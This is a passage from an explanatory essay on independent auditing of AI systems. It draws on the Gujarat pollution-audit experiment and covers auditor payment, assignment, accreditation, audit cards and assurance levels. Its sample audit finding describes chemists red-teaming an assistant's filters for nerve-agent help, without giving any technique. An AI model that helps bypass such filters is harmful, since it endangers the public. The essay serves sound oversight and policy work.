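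The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. Better incentives therefore changed how the same firms behaved, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Honest audits probably changed behaviour where plants expected a severe penalty, and the regulator treated extreme violations far more harshly than small ones. When it found a plant at more than ten times the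 limit, more than 70 per cent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, the figure was under 10 per cent.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect. The experiment didn't end false reporting. It lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. A tentative estimate puts the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300.

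### Carrying the experiment over to AI

Gujarat's system would suit bias audits of hiring tools fairly well. A second auditor can recalculate selection rates from the same records, and many employers need much the same audit. New York City could charge employers a fee, assign auditors by lottery and recheck one audit in five. The rechecks would probably find problems, as the State Comptroller's review did.

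Audits of the most capable models are harder to back-check. Two teams using the same instrument should get similar readings from a chimney, but two teams attacking the same AI assistant may get different results because one is more skilled, so a difference isn't evidence that either was dishonest. A judgement that a safety policy is adequate can't be measured again. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with a second auditor, they might guess what the other would say. Brundage and colleagues suggest first measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until somebody does that, an accuracy bonus makes sense only for the parts of an audit that auditors can count.

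A lottery also requires auditors who can do one another's work. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 firms all did the same kind of audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people to assess the most capable AI models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. A lottery among such groups could assign experts on deception to audit a claim about biological weapons. A regulator could instead draw lots among the groups qualified for each subject. It could also assign auditors for several years at a time, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for clients whose affairs take a long time to learn.

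AI auditors also have few potential clients. In other industries, a common rule is that no client should provide more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from only six leading AI developers would get about 17 per cent from each, and so would break the rule with all six. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors may need other kinds of client.

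The largest difference is what happens after a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, whereas the White House accord is voluntary. Truthful auditors may achieve little if a developer can ignore them without penalty.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from a pool | Fear of losing the fee | The developer may still choose the auditor and control access |
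| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient auditor | It needs enough qualified auditors, and the regulator may choose badly |
| Disclosure of interests | Hidden ties | The ties themselves |
| Cooling-off periods | Loyalty to a former employer, or hope of a job there | Fewer experts can work on each audit |
| Accreditation | Competition from incompetent auditors | The client may still choose and pay |
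| A body that audits the auditors | Careless or biased work | It needs legal powers and skilled inspectors |

Reforms to payment and assignment work best together. If a shared pool pays auditors but the developer chooses them, they can still win work by being lenient. If a regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, they will skip tests. Gujarat changed both payment and assignment, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no other market in which the company under audit didn't hire the auditor directly.

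Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes fields, or a levy on the industry. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they care about the losses they cover, which may not include harm to a rejected job applicant. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes one institution to handle accreditation, funding and independence, though a developer that gained influence over that institution would gain influence over all three.

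None of these payers can remove an auditor's fear of losing access. Auditors need a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, or at least a contract that covers several future models and that the developer can't end over an unwelcome finding.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest but also the weakest, because a reader who learns of a conflict still has to guess how much it mattered. AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. Bak-Coleman reads its employment check as missing recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also requires disclosure if a competitor owns the evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator.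 An auditor can close most of these gaps by disclosing more than the standard requires.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Because experts are scarce, they would let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks on an audit but not lead it. They also say lead auditors should own no shares in the company. The rules would get stricter with the assurance level. At AAL-1, auditors would only have to make standard disclosures. AAL-2 would add cooling-off periods and require auditors to have a range of clients. At AAL-3, funding would have to come from someone other than the audited company.

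Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The body would set standards, inspect audits and have the power to fine auditors or withdraw their credentials. One way to inspect an audit is a back-check, in which a second auditor repeats the audit with the same access. Brundage and colleagues also want many of the body's board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, to protect it from capture.

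### Who should be allowed to audit

Three of the ten experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) said that people mostly judge AI evaluators informally, by their reputation and past work. Accreditation would give buyers a firmer basis for judging evaluators. A think tank called interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit them, partly so that developers feel safe sharing confidential information with them.

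Established assessment firms want clear rules too. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited assessments, asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest before work starts and independent review of each assessor's quality. Desai also warns against hiring a firm to judge safeguards it helped design. Another auditor, in the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The accountancy body ACCA says in *AI assessments* that professionals with the right skills and ethics should lead the work, and presents accountants as already equipped for much of it.

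All three would gain from rules that favour established professions, but this doesn't make them wrong. In Gujarat, auditors sold reports for less than an honest audit cost, so a careful firm could hardly compete. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

The main objection to compulsory accreditation is that it could shut out researchers, journalists and civil society groups. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* cites outside evaluators' independence from companies and diverse expertise as strengths. Much of the best evidence about flawed systems has come from people without an auditor's licence, including the reporters who examined Rotterdam's welfare model and the students who searched for New York's missing bias audits. A two-person charity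 may be unable to manage a course fee and an annual inspection that a large firm would barely notice.

A sensible compromise is to require accreditation only for audits with legal consequences, such as those a developer must pass before selling a product. Anyone should remain free to test a public system and publish the results. Brundage and colleagues would also let people without accreditation do limited technical work on formal audits, and would train academics to take part. But accreditation doesn't prove independence. Gujarat's auditors all held certificates from the regulator while they were filing false reports.

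### What a report must contain

Readers can't judge an auditor's independence, or any other aspect of an audit, if the report doesn't describe it. Staufer and colleagues read 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. Only three covered how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly described people hired for comparison tests. Seven described the evaluators' access, computing power or time. None explained what change would make its findings out of date.

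As a remedy, Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a checklist that an auditor can publish separately or build into the report. It covers six subjects: who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditor should justify the choices made, state the assumptions and admit the limitations. Here is how a report on the hiring tool might fill in such a card, with a few additions:

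| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With this employer's settings, version 4.2 rejects qualified applicants aged 40 or over at a rate at most five percentage points above the rate for younger ones |
| Criterion | The whole 95 per cent confidence interval must be below five points |
| Auditors | Two statisticians and a recruitment specialist, none of whom has worked for the vendor |
| Selection and payment | The employer chose the auditors and paid a fixed fee |
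| Access granted | The tool's decisions on 8,000 qualified applicants, half of them aged 40 or over |
| Access refused | The training data, so the auditors cannot explain the cause of any gap |
| Method | Recruiters who could not see ages decided who was qualified; the auditors drew the sample |
| Result | The tool rejected 10 per cent of older and 8 per cent of younger applicants, a gap of 2 points (interval 0.7 to 3.3) |
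| Redactions | The vendor removed the cut-off score, which does not affect the conclusion |
| Assurance level | Reasonable assurance on this claim; no opinion on other kinds of bias |
| Review | A statistician from another firm repeated the calculations |
| Validity | Until the vendor changes the model or the employer changes its settings, and no later than 30 June 2027 |

The entry for refused access is easy to leave out, because auditors naturally describe what they saw.

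The vendor should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the vendor's objections and the auditor's answers, so that readers can tell whether a change fixed an error or gave in to the vendor.

Filling in an audit card takes time that small auditors may not have, and a dishonest auditor can fill it in falsely. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were. A report could get full marks for the item on review if its writers disclosed that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. This is a reasonable way to score disclosure, but a reader still has to decide whether an unreviewed audit is good enough.

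### How sure the auditor is

Accountants have standard ways to say how much confidence a reader should have in a conclusion, and AI auditors can borrow them.

**Reasonable assurance** is a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee. It means the auditor has gathered enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the gap was no more than five points."

With **limited assurance**, the auditor does less work and states only that this work revealed no problem: "Nothing we saw suggests that the gap was more than five points." Readers easily mistake this for the stronger statement. Such a conclusion provides little evidence if the auditor spent two days reading documents the vendor chose, so the report should describe the work next to the conclusion.

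An auditor who can't get enough evidence to confirm or reject a claim should refuse to give an opinion, which accountants call a **disclaimer**. For example, the auditor might write, "The vendor did not give us its applicants' ages, so we express no opinion on the gap." A disclaimer differs from an adverse opinion, which states that the claim is wrong.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as evidence against the company. They cite ISA 705, an international standard for financial auditors, but that standard normally leads to a disclaimer or a reservation about the missing evidence, not a finding that the accounts are wrong. A disclaimer is usually better for AI audits too, because the auditor often can't tell whether a vendor refused because of privacy law or because it has something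 to hide. If the report states the refusal and the vendor's reason, readers can draw their own inference.

### Rewriting an overclaim

A vendor might announce that "the model was audited and found safe". The sentence doesn't identify the auditor, the version, the harm the auditor looked for or the effort involved. Suppose that the audit consisted of three chemists attacking the vendor's assistant for 200 hours. The evidence would then support this finding:

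> Between 5 and 30 October 2026, three chemists spent a total of 200 hours trying to get useful help with making nerve agents from version 4.2 of the assistant, with its filters on. They did not succeed. The vendor refused to give us a version without filters, so we express no opinion on what the model would answer if someone bypassed the filters. We did not test for other dangers. This finding lapses if the vendor changes the model or the filters, if a new attack succeeds against similar products, or on 31 January 2027, whichever comes first. The vendor chose us and paid us a fixed fee.

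A vendor will want a shorter statement of the findings for its website, and the auditor should write that too, such as "In 200 hours, three chemists failed to get nerve-agent help from version 4.2 with its filters on." Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes a summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair. The contract should also let the auditor publicly correct the vendor if the vendor's advertising still says the system was "found safe".
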